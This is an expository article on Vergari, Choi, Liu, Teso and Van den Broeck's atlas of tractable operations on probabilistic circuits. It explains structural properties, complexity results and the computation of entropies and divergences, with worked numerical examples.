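# The Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations by Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues

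## What is a circuit, and which properties of its structure allow exact computation?

In *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (NeurIPS 2021), Antonio Vergari, YooJung Choi, Anji Liu, Stefano Teso and Guy Van den Broeck study exact computation with probability distributions. They focus on circuits, which are functions written as networks of sums and products. They ask which operations on circuits a computer can carry out both exactly and fast, and what structure the circuits must have for that.

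Many quantities in machine learning are sums or integrals over every possible state of a set of variables. Examples include the entropy of a distribution, which measures its uncertainty, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Researchers had been deriving exact algorithms for such quantities one at a time, and separately for each class of model. Liang and Van den Broeck had an algorithm for the divergence between two probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, a type of circuit. Computing the divergence involves computing an entropy, but Shih and Ermon's algorithm for entropy was for a different type of circuit, selective sum-product networks. Each new quantity required a new algorithm and proof for each model class. Vergari and colleagues instead break each quantity into a chain of simple operations, such as products and logarithms,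 and work out what each operation requires of its input circuits.

This approach has a precedent in logic. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) studied circuits of AND and OR gates that represent logical formulas. Translating a formula into a well-structured circuit can be slow, but one does it only once and can then use the circuit to answer many questions quickly. They compared more than a dozen classes of circuit by how compactly each represents formulas and by which operations each allows in polynomial time. If the inputs of each AND gate share no variables, for example, one can quickly test whether the formula can be true. If, in addition, no two inputs of an OR gate can be true together, one can quickly count the assignments that make the formula true. The condition on OR gates doesn't make any more operations fast without the condition on AND gates. Darwiche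 and Marquis advised system designers to list the operations an application needs, and then pick the most compact class that supports them all.

Vergari and colleagues extend this from truth values to numbers. Sums and products replace OR and AND, and the atlas adds powers, quotients, logarithms and exponentials. It also covers divergences, which have no direct counterpart in logic. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) later put the logical and probabilistic results in one framework.

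### Circuits

A circuit is a directed acyclic graph (a network of arrows without loops) with three kinds of unit. An input unit computes a simple function of one or a few variables. A product unit multiplies its incoming values. A sum unit multiplies each incoming value by a fixed weight and adds the results. The output of the last unit is the value of the function that the circuit computes. If that value is never negative, the circuit is a probabilistic circuit and encodes a probability distribution, though its values need not add up to 1.

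Two small circuits over two binary variables, X1 and X2, will serve as the running example. Write [X1=1] for the function that equals 1 when X1 is 1 and equals 0 otherwise. Write B(a) for the distribution that gives X2=1 probability a and X2=0 probability 1−a. Then let

p = 0.6·[X1=1]·B(0.5) + 0.4·[X1=0]·B(0.25)

q = 0.5·[X1=1]·B(0.25) + 0.5·[X1=0]·B(0.5)

Each circuit is a sum unit over two product units, and each product unit has two input units. When X1 and X2 are both 1, the first term of p is 0.6·1·0.5 = 0.3 and the second is 0.4·0·0.25 = 0, so p is 0.3. The full list of values is short:

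| X1 | X2 | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The scope of a unit is the set of variables it depends on. The unit [X1=1] has scope {X1}, and the product and sum units of p have scope {X1, X2}. The support of a unit is the set of assignments for which its value is not zero. All four assignments are in the support of p, but its first product unit is non-zero only where X1 is 1. The size of a circuit, written |p|, is its number of edges, which is six for p. Evaluating a circuit takes a fixed amount of work per edge, so running time is naturally measured in terms of size.

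A circuit can be far smaller than the formula produced by multiplying it out. For example, a circuit with one product unit over 20 sum units, each with two inputs, has 60 edges, but its expanded formula has 2^20 terms, more than a million.

Several well-known models are circuits. A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted average of bell curves, is a single sum unit with the bell curves as its inputs. Hidden Markov models, which explain a sequence of observations by a hidden state that changes from step to step, become deeper circuits with sum units at every step. In a Chow-Liu tree, each variable depends directly on at most one other variable. A small example is p, where X1 is 1 with probability 0.6, and X2 is then 1 with probability 0.5 or 0.25, depending on X1. Decision trees are also circuits, but they usually compute a prediction rather than a probability. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic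 Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, notes that the idea is decades old and has had many names, including arithmetic circuits, AND/OR graphs and sum-product networks.

### Summing out variables in one pass

Evaluating a circuit is always easy when every variable has a known value, but computing a probability can be hard when some values are unknown. Getting p(X2=1) from the table only requires adding 0.3 and 0.1, but the same method for 100 binary variables would need a table with about 10^30 rows.

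In *Probabilistic Circuits* (2020), the manuscript the atlas relies on for its basic theory, Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck call a class of questions tractable for a class of models if an algorithm answers them exactly in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding an assignment that makes a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for counting the assignments that make a formula true, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for either kind of problem. Summing out variables exactly is #P-hard for graphical models in general, as Van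 den Broeck and Choi (2023) note in *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*, so a class of models that allows it in polynomial time has to be restricted in some way.

For circuits, two restrictions, smoothness and decomposability, are enough. A circuit is smooth if all inputs of each sum unit have the same scope. The circuit p is smooth because both of its product units depend on X1 and X2, whereas [X1=1] + [X2=1] is not smooth. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each product unit have disjoint scopes. Each product unit of p multiplies a function of X1 by a function of X2, so p is decomposable. The product [X1=1]·[X1=0] is not decomposable, since both factors depend on X1. The circuit q has the same graph as p and is smooth and decomposable for the same reasons.

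To compute p(X2=1), set X2 to 1 in the two B units, which gives 0.5 and 0.25, and sum over the values x of X1:

Σ p(x, 1) = Σ ( 0.6·[x=1]·0.5 + 0.4·[x=0]·0.25 )

= 0.6·Σ([x=1]·0.5) + 0.4·Σ([x=0]·0.25)

= 0.6·(Σ[x=1])·0.5 + 0.4·(Σ[x=0])·0.25

= 0.6·1·0.5 + 0.4·1·0.25 = 0.4

The second line moves the summation past the sum unit, to each of its inputs. The third line moves it past the product units, which is valid because decomposability guarantees that only one factor in each product depends on X1. The summation is now at the input units, where it covers a single variable and is trivial.

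In a larger circuit, the same two steps repeat at every level. The algorithm evaluates the circuit as usual, except that an input unit returns its total over any variables that one wants to sum out. With continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum, and a bell curve returns 1. Evaluation crosses each edge once, so it takes time proportional to |p|, whichever variables one sums out. This is the theorem on tractable integration that Vergari and colleagues use at the end of every chain of operations. It requires a smooth and decomposable circuit whose input functions are easy to integrate. Dividing two of these results gives a conditional probability. For instance, the probability that X1 is 1 given that X2 is 1 is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

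Without either of the two properties, the pass can return the wrong total. The product [X1=1]·[X1=0] is zero for every assignment, so its total is 0, but the pass sums each factor separately and returns 1·1 = 1. The sum [X1=1] + [X2=1] has a total of 4 over the four assignments, since each term equals 1 in two of them. The pass returns 1 + 1 = 2 because it leaves out a factor of 2 in each term for the variable that the term does not contain.

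Choi and colleagues also prove a converse: if the pass gives correct answers on a graph for every choice of weights and input functions, then the graph must be smooth and decomposable. This result applies only to the pass, and other methods may succeed where it fails. For example, determinantal point processes, which Van den Broeck (2024) discusses in *Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, can be summed efficiently, although some of them have no small circuit of this kind.

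Smoothness is much easier to obtain than decomposability. One can make a decomposable circuit smooth by multiplying in the missing variables. For example, [X1=1] becomes [X1=1]·([X2=1] + [X2=0]), which has the same value everywhere. This increases the size at most quadratically, and Peharz therefore calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property". The method can fail for continuous variables with an unbounded range, where the integral of the added factor is infinite. There is no similarly easy way to make a circuit decomposable, since a general polynomial-time method would also solve #P-hard summation problems. Circuits with both properties can still approximate any density, but requiring these properties for exact computation means that some distributions that a graphical model represents compactly need a circuit of exponential size.

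### Determinism and compatibility

Computing an entropy or a divergence involves operations such as logarithms, quotients and products before the final summation, and for these a circuit generally needs more than smoothness and decomposability.

A circuit is deterministic if the inputs of each sum unit have disjoint supports, so that at most one of them is non-zero for any assignment. In p, one product unit is non-zero only where X1 is 1 and the other only where X1 is 0, so p is deterministic, and so is q. A mixture of two bell curves is not, because both curves are positive everywhere. Researchers had valued determinism mainly for finding the most probable assignment, because the largest value of a deterministic sum is the largest value of any of its weighted terms. In p, the two terms peak at 0.6·0.5 and 0.4·0.75, both equal to 0.3, which is the highest entry in the table. In the atlas,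 determinism matters because it lets a function such as the logarithm act on each term of a sum separately.

Summing out a variable can destroy determinism. Summing X1 out of p leaves 0.6·B(0.5) + 0.4·B(0.25), where both terms are non-zero for either value of X2. This sum simplifies to B(0.4), but larger sums may have no small deterministic equivalent. In a naive Bayes model, many features depend only on one class variable. Summing out the class leaves a smooth and decomposable circuit of linear size. Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche showed in 2017 that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some functions of this form have no polynomial-size circuit that makes the most probable assignment easy to find. Circuits that are both decomposable and deterministic make it easy to find, so under that assumption these functions have no polynomial-size circuit with both properties.

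Two smooth and decomposable circuits are compatible if, whenever a product unit in one has the same scope as a product unit in the other, both units split that scope in the same way and the corresponding parts are also compatible. For example, f(X1)·g(X2,X3) and h(X1)·k(X2,X3) both split {X1, X2, X3} into {X1} and {X2, X3}, so they are compatible as long as g and k are. To multiply them, one can pair the factors as (f·h)(X1) and (g·k)(X2,X3), which gives another decomposable product. Pairing factors in this way is the core of the algorithm for multiplying circuits. If the second circuit were instead h(X1,X2)·k(X3), it would split the variables into {X1, X2} and {X3}. If g and h do not factorise any further, no such pairing exists, because g and h share X2 and would have to go in the same factor, which would then contain all three variables.

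A circuit is structured-decomposable if it is compatible with itself, meaning that all its product units with the same scope split that scope in the same way. A hidden Markov model is structured-decomposable when written so that every product unit separates the next observation from all later ones. The sum f(X1)·g(X2,X3) + h(X1,X2)·k(X3) is smooth and decomposable, but it is not structured-decomposable if g and h do not factorise. Choi and colleagues describe the pattern of splits with a vtree, a tree whose leaves are the variables. Two circuits that follow the same vtree are compatible. The atlas's definition is somewhat looser because it allows the factors of a product to be regrouped before the splits are compared.

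Regrouping matters most for products that factorise completely. One can group f(X1)·g(X2)·h(X3) as f·(g·h) or as (f·g)·h, which matches either of the two splits above. A circuit is omni-compatible if it is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit over its variables. Vergari and colleagues observe that such a circuit must be a weighted sum of fully factorised products. Ensembles of decision trees have this form. A leaf that applies when X1 is 1 and X3 is 0 contributes the product [X1=1]·[X3=0] times its prediction. The circuits p and q are also omni-compatible, and therefore structured-decomposable and compatible with each other. This is inevitable with only two variables, because there is only one way to split {X1, X2}.

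## Which operations can be done on circuits efficiently, and when do they become hard?

Each operation in the atlas takes one or two circuits and returns another circuit. Multiplying p by q, for example, gives a circuit whose value at every assignment is the value of p times the value of q. The results that Vergari and colleagues prove for seven operations fit in one table:

| Operation | Condition on the inputs | Properties of the output | Running time | Hardness |
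|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | none | decomposable if both inputs are; structured-decomposable if both inputs are and they are compatible | sum of the sizes | NP-hard if the output must be deterministic |
| Product p·q | compatible | decomposable; deterministic or structured-decomposable if both inputs are | product of the sizes | #P-hard without compatibility |
| Natural power pⁿ | structured-decomposable | structured-decomposable; deterministic if p is | n-th power of the size | #P-hard without structured decomposability |
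| Real power p^α | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | the same three; structured-decomposable if p is | linear | #P-hard without determinism |
| Quotient p/q | compatible, q deterministic | decomposable; deterministic if p is too; structured-decomposable if both inputs are | product of the sizes | #P-hard without determinism |
| Logarithm | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | smooth, decomposable; structured-decomposable if p is | linear | #P-hard without determinism |
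| Exponential | a linear function of the variables | omni-compatible | linear | #P-hard in general |

The algorithms assume the operation is easy on input units, as it is for most simple functions. Real powers and logarithms apply only to probabilistic circuits. Since 0 has no reciprocal or logarithm, the atlas sets the result to 0 wherever the input is 0.

The properties of the output matter because the output of one operation is often the input of the next. Every chain of operations ends in a sum or integral, which needs a decomposable circuit, so all the algorithms in the table preserve decomposability. Some also preserve other properties. For example, a real power of a deterministic circuit is also deterministic, so one can then take its logarithm. The logarithm of a deterministic circuit is generally not deterministic, so while one can still multiply it by a compatible circuit, the table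 lists no efficient way to divide by it.

When circuits have different variables, one circuit can be compatible with each of two others but not with their product. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* gives an example with circuits of the form f(A)·g(B,C), f′(A)·g′(B,D) and h(C)·k(D). The last circuit is compatible with each of the other two because it shares only one variable with each. But the product of the first two has a factor over B, C and D, while h(C)·k(D) separates C from D, so the last circuit is not compatible with that product. This cannot happen if all the circuits have the same variables.

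### Sums and products

Adding two circuits takes one new sum unit with both circuits as its inputs. The result is rarely deterministic. In p + q, for example, both terms are positive for every assignment. Shen, Choi and Darwiche showed in 2016 that finding a deterministic circuit for a sum is NP-hard, even if the two inputs are deterministic and compatible.

The product algorithm starts at the output units of the two circuits and works back towards the input units. When it meets two sum units, it multiplies out:

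(Σ aᵢ·pᵢ) · (Σ bⱼ·qⱼ) = Σ aᵢ·bⱼ·(pᵢ·qⱼ)

The sum on the right runs over all pairs of i and j, and each pair leaves a smaller product pᵢ·qⱼ to compute. To multiply two product units, the algorithm pairs up their factors by scope, which compatibility makes possible. It replaces two input units with a single input unit that represents their product. For a binary variable, that means multiplying two pairs of numbers. For two bell curves, the product is another bell curve times a constant.

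On the running example, multiplying out the sum units of p and q gives four terms. Two of them contain [X1=1]·[X1=0], which is always zero, so the algorithm drops them. This leaves

p·q = 0.6·0.5·[X1=1]·(B(0.5)·B(0.25)) + 0.4·0.5·[X1=0]·(B(0.25)·B(0.5))

The function B(0.5)·B(0.25) equals 0.5·0.25 = 0.125 when X2 is 1 and 0.5·0.75 = 0.375 when X2 is 0. These values sum to 0.5, so the whole product sums to 0.3·0.5 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying the two columns of the earlier table row by row and adding the results gives the same total, 0.0375 + 0.1125 + 0.025 + 0.075 = 0.25.

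The same pair of units can come up many times in a larger circuit, so the algorithm stores the result for each pair and reuses it. Two sum units with s and t inputs take s·t steps, and adding this up over all pairs gives at most |p|·|q| steps, written O(|p||q|). The new circuit is often much smaller than |p|·|q|, but it can be that large, so circuits can grow quickly over a chain of many products. If q is a weighted sum of k fully factorised products, p only has to be smooth and decomposable, and the number of steps is proportional to k·|p|.

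Determinism also shrinks the result, because terms with disjoint supports vanish. The effect is greatest when a deterministic circuit is multiplied by itself. Each input of a sum unit then overlaps only with itself, so the algorithm never has to match two different product units. The multiplication takes linear time, even if the circuit is not structured-decomposable. Earlier product algorithms, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, worked on circuits that were both compatible and deterministic, but Vergari and colleagues show that compatibility is enough.

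### Powers, quotients and logarithms

For a natural number n, one can compute pⁿ by repeated multiplication, which takes O(|p|ⁿ) time. This doesn't work for other exponents, such as −1 or 0.5, and in general a power of a sum is not the sum of the powers: 1/(1+1) is 0.5, while 1/1 + 1/1 is 2. But if at most one term of a sum is non-zero, the power of the sum is just the power of that term. In a deterministic circuit, this holds at every sum unit. At product units no condition is necessary, since (x·y)^α always equals x^α·y^α. To raise a deterministic circuit to a power, one therefore keeps the graph and raises each weight and each input function to that power. For the reciprocal of p this gives

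1/p = (1/0.6)·[X1=1]·(1/B(0.5)) + (1/0.4)·[X1=0]·(1/B(0.25))

The values of 1/B(0.5) are 2 and 2, which add up to 4. Those of 1/B(0.25) are 4 and 4/3, which add up to 16/3. The total is 4/0.6 + (16/3)/0.4 = 20. The table of values gives the same total, 1/0.3 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.3 = 20.

A quotient needs no algorithm of its own, because p/q is p times the reciprocal of q. If q is deterministic, its reciprocal has the same graph as q, so it is compatible with p whenever q is. Only q has to be deterministic. In the example,

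p/q = (0.6/0.5)·[X1=1]·(B(0.5)/B(0.25)) + (0.4/0.5)·[X1=0]·(B(0.25)/B(0.5))

and this sums to 1.2·(8/3) + 0.8·2 = 4.8.

The logarithm passes through a deterministic sum unit for the same reason as a power does. At a product unit it turns the product into a sum, and the new terms need extra factors to keep the circuit smooth. For a product f(X1)·g(X2), the result is

log f(X1)·[g(X2)≠0] + [f(X1)≠0]·log g(X2)

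The indicators also make the result zero wherever f·g is zero. Applied to p, and after dropping terms that are always zero, the method gives

log p = [X1=1]·(log 0.6 + log B(0.5)) + [X1=0]·(log 0.4 + log B(0.25))

When X1 and X2 are both 1, this is log 0.6 + log 0.5 = log 0.3, as expected. The terms log 0.6 and log B(0.5) are both non-zero there, so the output is no longer deterministic. But at most three terms of any new sum can be non-zero at once, and these terms share the support of a single product unit of p, so one can still match each unit of p with its few counterparts in log p. Multiplying p by its logarithm, the main step in computing an entropy, therefore takes only linear time.

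*Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) classes the power and the logarithm, along with maximisation, as "deterministic operations" because they depend on determinism.

### Why determinism does not rescue the exponential

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, but there is no similar rule for the exponential of a product. For example, e^(2·3) is e⁶, which is neither e²·e³ = e⁵ nor e² + e³. Determinism helps only at sum units, so it doesn't solve this problem at product units.

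Exponentiation is easy when the function has no products of variables, as in θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂ + θ₃X₃. The exponential of this function is e^(θ₁X₁)·e^(θ₂X₂)·e^(θ₃X₃), a single fully factorised product. Putting a deterministic sum unit over several such products gives a mixture of truncated exponentials. In 2021, Vergari and colleagues knew of no larger tractable class and left the search for one as an open problem.

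### The hardness proofs

All the #P-hardness proofs for these operations follow the same plan. If the output could be built as a decomposable circuit in polynomial time, it could also be summed over all assignments in polynomial time. So it is enough to show that computing this sum is #P-hard. No method, whether or not it is in the atlas, can then compute the sum efficiently for every input unless #P-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

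To show that computing the product of two circuits can be hard, Vergari and colleagues start from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Counting the assignments that satisfy every clause is #P-hard. The counting would be easy if no two clauses shared a variable, because one could count the solutions of each clause and multiply. The reduction therefore gives every clause its own copy of every variable and uses another circuit to make the copies agree. This construction comes from *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019), where Khosravi, Choi and colleagues used it to prove that averaging the predictions of one circuit over the distribution of another is #P-hard if the circuits can follow different vtrees.

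A smaller formula with two variables per clause is enough to see how this works. Take the clauses "A or B" and "not A, or B". The copies form a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each clause:

| | Clause 1: A or B | Clause 2: not A, or B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of A | A1 | A2 |
| Copies of B | B1 | B2 |

One circuit, *agree*, equals 1 if all copies in each row have the same value, and 0 otherwise. It is a product with one factor per variable, each a sum of two terms, "all copies true" and "all copies false". The other circuit, *check*, equals 1 if every column satisfies its clause, and 0 otherwise. It is a product with one factor per clause, each a sum over the ways to satisfy that clause. There are three ways here, and seven for a 3SAT clause. If a variable does not occur in a clause, its copy in that column can take either value.

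Each circuit is easy to sum on its own. *agree* accepts 2·2 = 4 of the 16 ways to fill in the grid, and *check* accepts 3·3 = 9. The product of the two circuits equals 1 only for grids that both accept, and each of these grids corresponds to one solution of the original formula. Here the product sums to 2, since B has to be true and A can be either true or false.

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the grid has n·m cells, and each circuit's size is proportional to that number. An efficient algorithm for summing the product of two such circuits would therefore efficiently count the solutions of any 3SAT formula. Both circuits are deterministic and structured-decomposable. They lack only compatibility, because one splits the grid into rows and the other into columns.

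The same two circuits show that squaring is hard without structured decomposability. The circuit *agree* + *check* is smooth and decomposable, and its square is

agree² + check² + 2·agree·check

In the example, the three parts sum to 4, 9 and 4, so the square sums to 17. The first two sums are easy to compute because each circuit is deterministic. If the total were also easy to compute, subtracting the first two sums from it and halving the result would give the number of solutions, (17 − 4 − 9)/2 = 2.

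Structured decomposability makes it tractable to square or cube a circuit, but not to raise it to a power that grows with the problem. Given a 3SAT formula with m clauses and n variables, one can build a structured-decomposable circuit whose value is the fraction of clauses that an assignment satisfies. The value is 1 for a solution and at most 1 − 1/m for any other assignment. Raising the circuit to a high enough power shrinks these smaller values towards zero. The sum over all assignments is then at least 1 if the formula has a solution, and below 1 if it has none. The exponent only needs to be slightly more than 0.7·m·n, so an algorithm polynomial in both the circuit's size and the exponent would solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

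For reciprocals, the hard circuits have the form 1 + e^(−w(x)), up to a constant factor, where w is a weighted sum of binary variables plus a constant. The reciprocal is the prediction of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that the average prediction of such a model is #P-hard to compute, even if all its variables are independent. The circuit is a sum of two fully factorised products, so it is omni-compatible. Even the strongest condition on scopes therefore doesn't make reciprocals tractable without determinism. Quotients are also hard, because a reciprocal is a quotient whose numerator is 1.

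The proof for the logarithm uses equally simple circuits, 1 + e^(−w(x)) and 2 + e^(−w(x)). It starts from the problem of counting the ways to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each assignment x stands for one division, and swapping the two groups gives its mirror image. Vergari and colleagues choose the weights so that log₂(2 + e^(−w(x))) − log₂(1 + e^(−w(x))), summed over a division and its mirror image, is very close to 0 if the groups balance and very close to 1 if they don't. The total over all assignments is therefore close to the number of unbalanced mirror pairs. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, there are four mirror pairs and the total is about 3, so one pair balances, with 1 and 2 in one group and 3 in the other.

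For the exponential, the reduction starts from the Ising model, a physics model in which neighbouring variables on a network interact, each taking the value −1 or +1. The sum of all the interactions can be written as a small circuit. Summing the exponential of this circuit over all assignments gives the partition function, which is #P-hard to compute.

These are worst-case results: no efficient algorithm can handle every pair of incompatible circuits or every non-deterministic circuit, assuming that #P-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. A particular circuit that lacks the property may still be easy. For example, summing X1 out of p leaves a non-deterministic circuit, but its reciprocal is easy to compute because the circuit simplifies to B(0.4). *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) identifies a class of circuits that can be multiplied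 efficiently even if they follow different vtrees. When a property is missing, the atlas doesn't guarantee an efficient algorithm, but it may still be worth looking for special structure or settling for an approximation.

### Could other functions join the list?

Vergari and colleagues also ask which other functions one could apply to a circuit in this way. The algorithms above work because each function turns sums or products into sums or products of simpler pieces. A lemma that they call "Atlas Completeness" lists all continuous functions f that can do this, with β standing for any constant:

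| Rule for f | Form of f |
|---|---|
| f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y) | β·x |
| f(x·y) = f(x)·f(y) | x^β |
| f(x·y) = f(x) + f(y) | β·log x |
| f(x+y) = f(x)·f(y) | e^(β·x) |

The rule in the top row is Cauchy's functional equation. If f(1) = β, then adding 1 repeatedly gives f(2) = 2β, f(3) = 3β and so on, and dividing 1 into n equal parts gives f(1/n) = β/n. So f(x) = β·x for every fraction x, and by continuity for every real number. The other rows reduce to this one by a change of variable. For instance, if f(x·y) = f(x)·f(y), then g(x) = log f(e^x) satisfies Cauchy's equation, so g(x) = β·x and f(x) = x^β.

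The lemma also helps explain the conditions in the main table. Apart from the constant 0, only f(x) = x turns sums into sums and products into products. Powers and logarithms can be applied to each factor of a product separately, but to each term of a sum only if the circuit is deterministic. The exponential can be applied to each term of a sum separately, but not to each factor of a product.

The completeness is narrow, however. The lemma does not cover discontinuous functions, such as a threshold, or operations that compare different assignments, such as finding the most probable one. It also requires each rule to hold for all numbers x and y, whereas the values in a particular circuit may be much more restricted. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* has a more general rule that allows for this. Any function with f(0) = 0 passes through a deterministic sum unit, and there are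 further functions that pass through a product unit if all but one of its factors are always 0 or 1. In p, every product has an indicator as a factor, so even the sine is easy to apply:

sin p = [X1=1]·sin(0.6·B(0.5)) + [X1=0]·sin(0.4·B(0.25))

The same works for a single decision tree, where one simply replaces the prediction at each leaf with its sine.

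## How do the operations combine to compute entropies and divergences?

Vergari and colleagues write each entropy or divergence as a pipeline, a chain of operations on circuits that ends in an integral, or in a sum if the variables are discrete. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, for example, is

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x)) dx

and its pipeline has four steps:

1. r = p/q
2. s = log r
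3. t = p·s
4. integrate t

One can find which circuits a pipeline works for by tracing the requirements backwards from the final integral. The integral requires t to be smooth and decomposable. Since t is the product of p and s, it is enough for p and s to be compatible. The logarithm s = log r splits its variables in the same way as r, so s is compatible with p if r is. Taking the logarithm also requires r to be deterministic. The quotient r = p/q is easy to compute if p and q are compatible and q is deterministic. It is then compatible with p, and it is deterministic if p is. The divergence is therefore tractable if p and q are compatible and both deterministic.

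The same trace gives a running time, though not the best one. The quotient can have |p|·|q| edges, so multiplying its logarithm by p could take |p|²·|q| steps. Vergari and colleagues get a better bound by splitting the integrand:

p·log(p/q) = p·log p − p·log q

The integral of the first term, p log p, is minus the entropy of p. Computing it takes linear time because p and log p have matching supports. The integral of the second term, p log q, is minus the cross-entropy of p and q. Computing it takes O(|p||q|) time because the circuit for log q is only a constant factor larger than the circuit for q. Computing the divergence therefore also takes O(|p||q|) time.

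The divergence is #P-hard to compute without determinism, even for compatible circuits. If p is the constant 1, the divergence is minus the sum of log q over all assignments, and the hardness proof for the logarithm showed that this sum is #P-hard to compute.

### The divergence on the running example

The first step gives the quotient from the previous section:

r = 1.2·[X1=1]·(B(0.5)/B(0.25)) + 0.8·[X1=0]·(B(0.25)/B(0.5))

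Its logarithm is

s = [X1=1]·(log 1.2 + log(B(0.5)/B(0.25))) + [X1=0]·(log 0.8 + log(B(0.25)/B(0.5)))

Multiplying by p keeps the two branches apart:

t = 0.6·[X1=1]·B(0.5)·(log 1.2 + log(B(0.5)/B(0.25))) + 0.4·[X1=0]·B(0.25)·(log 0.8 + log(B(0.25)/B(0.5)))

It remains to sum over X2 in each branch. In the first branch, B(0.5)·log(B(0.5)/B(0.25)) sums to 0.5·log 2 + 0.5·log(2/3) ≈ 0.144. In the second, the corresponding sum is 0.25·log 0.5 + 0.75·log 1.5 ≈ 0.131. Since B(0.5) and B(0.25) each sum to 1, the result is

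KL(p‖q) ≈ 0.6·(log 1.2 + 0.144) + 0.4·(log 0.8 + 0.131) ≈ 0.196 − 0.037 = 0.159

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Going through the table of values row by row gives the same total, 0.263 − 0.067 − 0.092 + 0.055 = 0.159.

Each branch compares the two weights and then adds the divergence between the two B units. This is an instance of the chain rule, which, as *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) explains, splits the divergence over products and disjoint unions of sets. Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, apply it to every unit of two circuits that have the same graph but different weights, and credit the method to the atlas. If a sum unit has weights θᵢ in one circuit and θ′ᵢ in the other, its divergence is

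Σ θᵢ·(log θᵢ − log θ′ᵢ + KLᵢ)

where KLᵢ is the divergence between the i-th inputs. At a product unit, the divergences of the inputs add up. This gives KL(p‖q) only if the circuits are deterministic. Otherwise it also counts differences in which branch produced an assignment. For example, 0.6·B(0.5) + 0.4·B(0.5) and 0.5·B(0.5) + 0.5·B(0.5) are the same distribution, but the formula gives about 0.02 instead of 0.

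The atlas's divergence also differs from the standard one when p is positive somewhere that q is zero. The standard divergence, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012) define in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, is then infinite. The atlas sets quotients and logarithms to 0 wherever they are undefined, so its integral covers only the assignments where p and q are both non-zero. For example, replacing q with [X1=1]·B(0.5), which is zero wherever X1 is 0, makes the standard divergence infinite, but the pipeline returns 0.6·log 0.6 ≈ −0.306, even though a divergence between probability distributions is never negative. Summing p over the support of q detects this case. Here the sum is 0.6 rather than 1, so q misses part of p's support. The check takes little compute when q is deterministic, because replacing each of its weights with 1 and each input function with an indicator of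 its support gives a circuit for the support of q.

### What each query needs

Vergari and colleagues apply the same method to a list of entropies and divergences. All the circuits in this table are smooth and decomposable:

| Query | Formula | Further conditions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | −∫ p·log p | p deterministic | linear |
| Rényi entropy, real order α > 0 | 1/(1−α) · log ∫ p^α | p deterministic | linear |
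| Rényi entropy, whole order α ≥ 2 | the same | p structured-decomposable | α-th power of the size |
| Squared loss | ∫ (p−q)² | compatible | quadratic |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | −log( ∫ p·q / √(∫ p² · ∫ q²) ) | compatible | quadratic |
| Cross-entropy | −∫ p·log q | compatible, q deterministic | product of the sizes |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | ∫ p·log(p/q) | compatible, both deterministic | product of the sizes |
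| Itakura-Saito divergence | ∫ (p/q − log(p/q) − 1) | compatible, both deterministic | product of the sizes |
| Rényi divergence, real order α | 1/(α−1) · log ∫ p^α·q^(1−α) | compatible, both deterministic | product of the sizes |

The squared loss and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence contain no logarithm or quotient of a circuit, so they don't need determinism. But they contain p² and q², so each circuit must also be structured-decomposable. On the running example, p·q sums to 0.25, p² to 0.28 and q² to 0.28125. The squared loss is therefore 0.28 + 0.28125 − 2·0.25 = 0.06125, and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is about 0.116. Gaussian mixtures are not deterministic, so the atlas gives an exact Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two of them but no exact Kullback-Leibler divergence. Closed forms for the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence already existed for Gaussian mixtures and a few others, and the atlas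 extends them to deep circuits.

The formula for the Itakura-Saito divergence integrates the constant 1 over the region where both supports overlap, so that region must be bounded when the variables are continuous.

**Shannon entropy.** Shih and Ermon (2020), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Variational Inference in Discrete Graphical Models*, had already found a linear-time algorithm for the entropy of a deterministic circuit. They needed it because they approximate a complicated distribution with a circuit by maximising a quantity that includes the circuit's entropy. Their algorithm assumes that every unit is a normalised distribution. It adds the inputs' entropies at a product unit, and at a sum unit it adds the entropy of the weights to the weighted average of the inputs' entropies. For p this gives 0.673 + 0.6·0.693 + 0.4·0.562 ≈ 1.314 nats. The atlas reaches the same result with a shorter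 proof, by multiplying p by log p.

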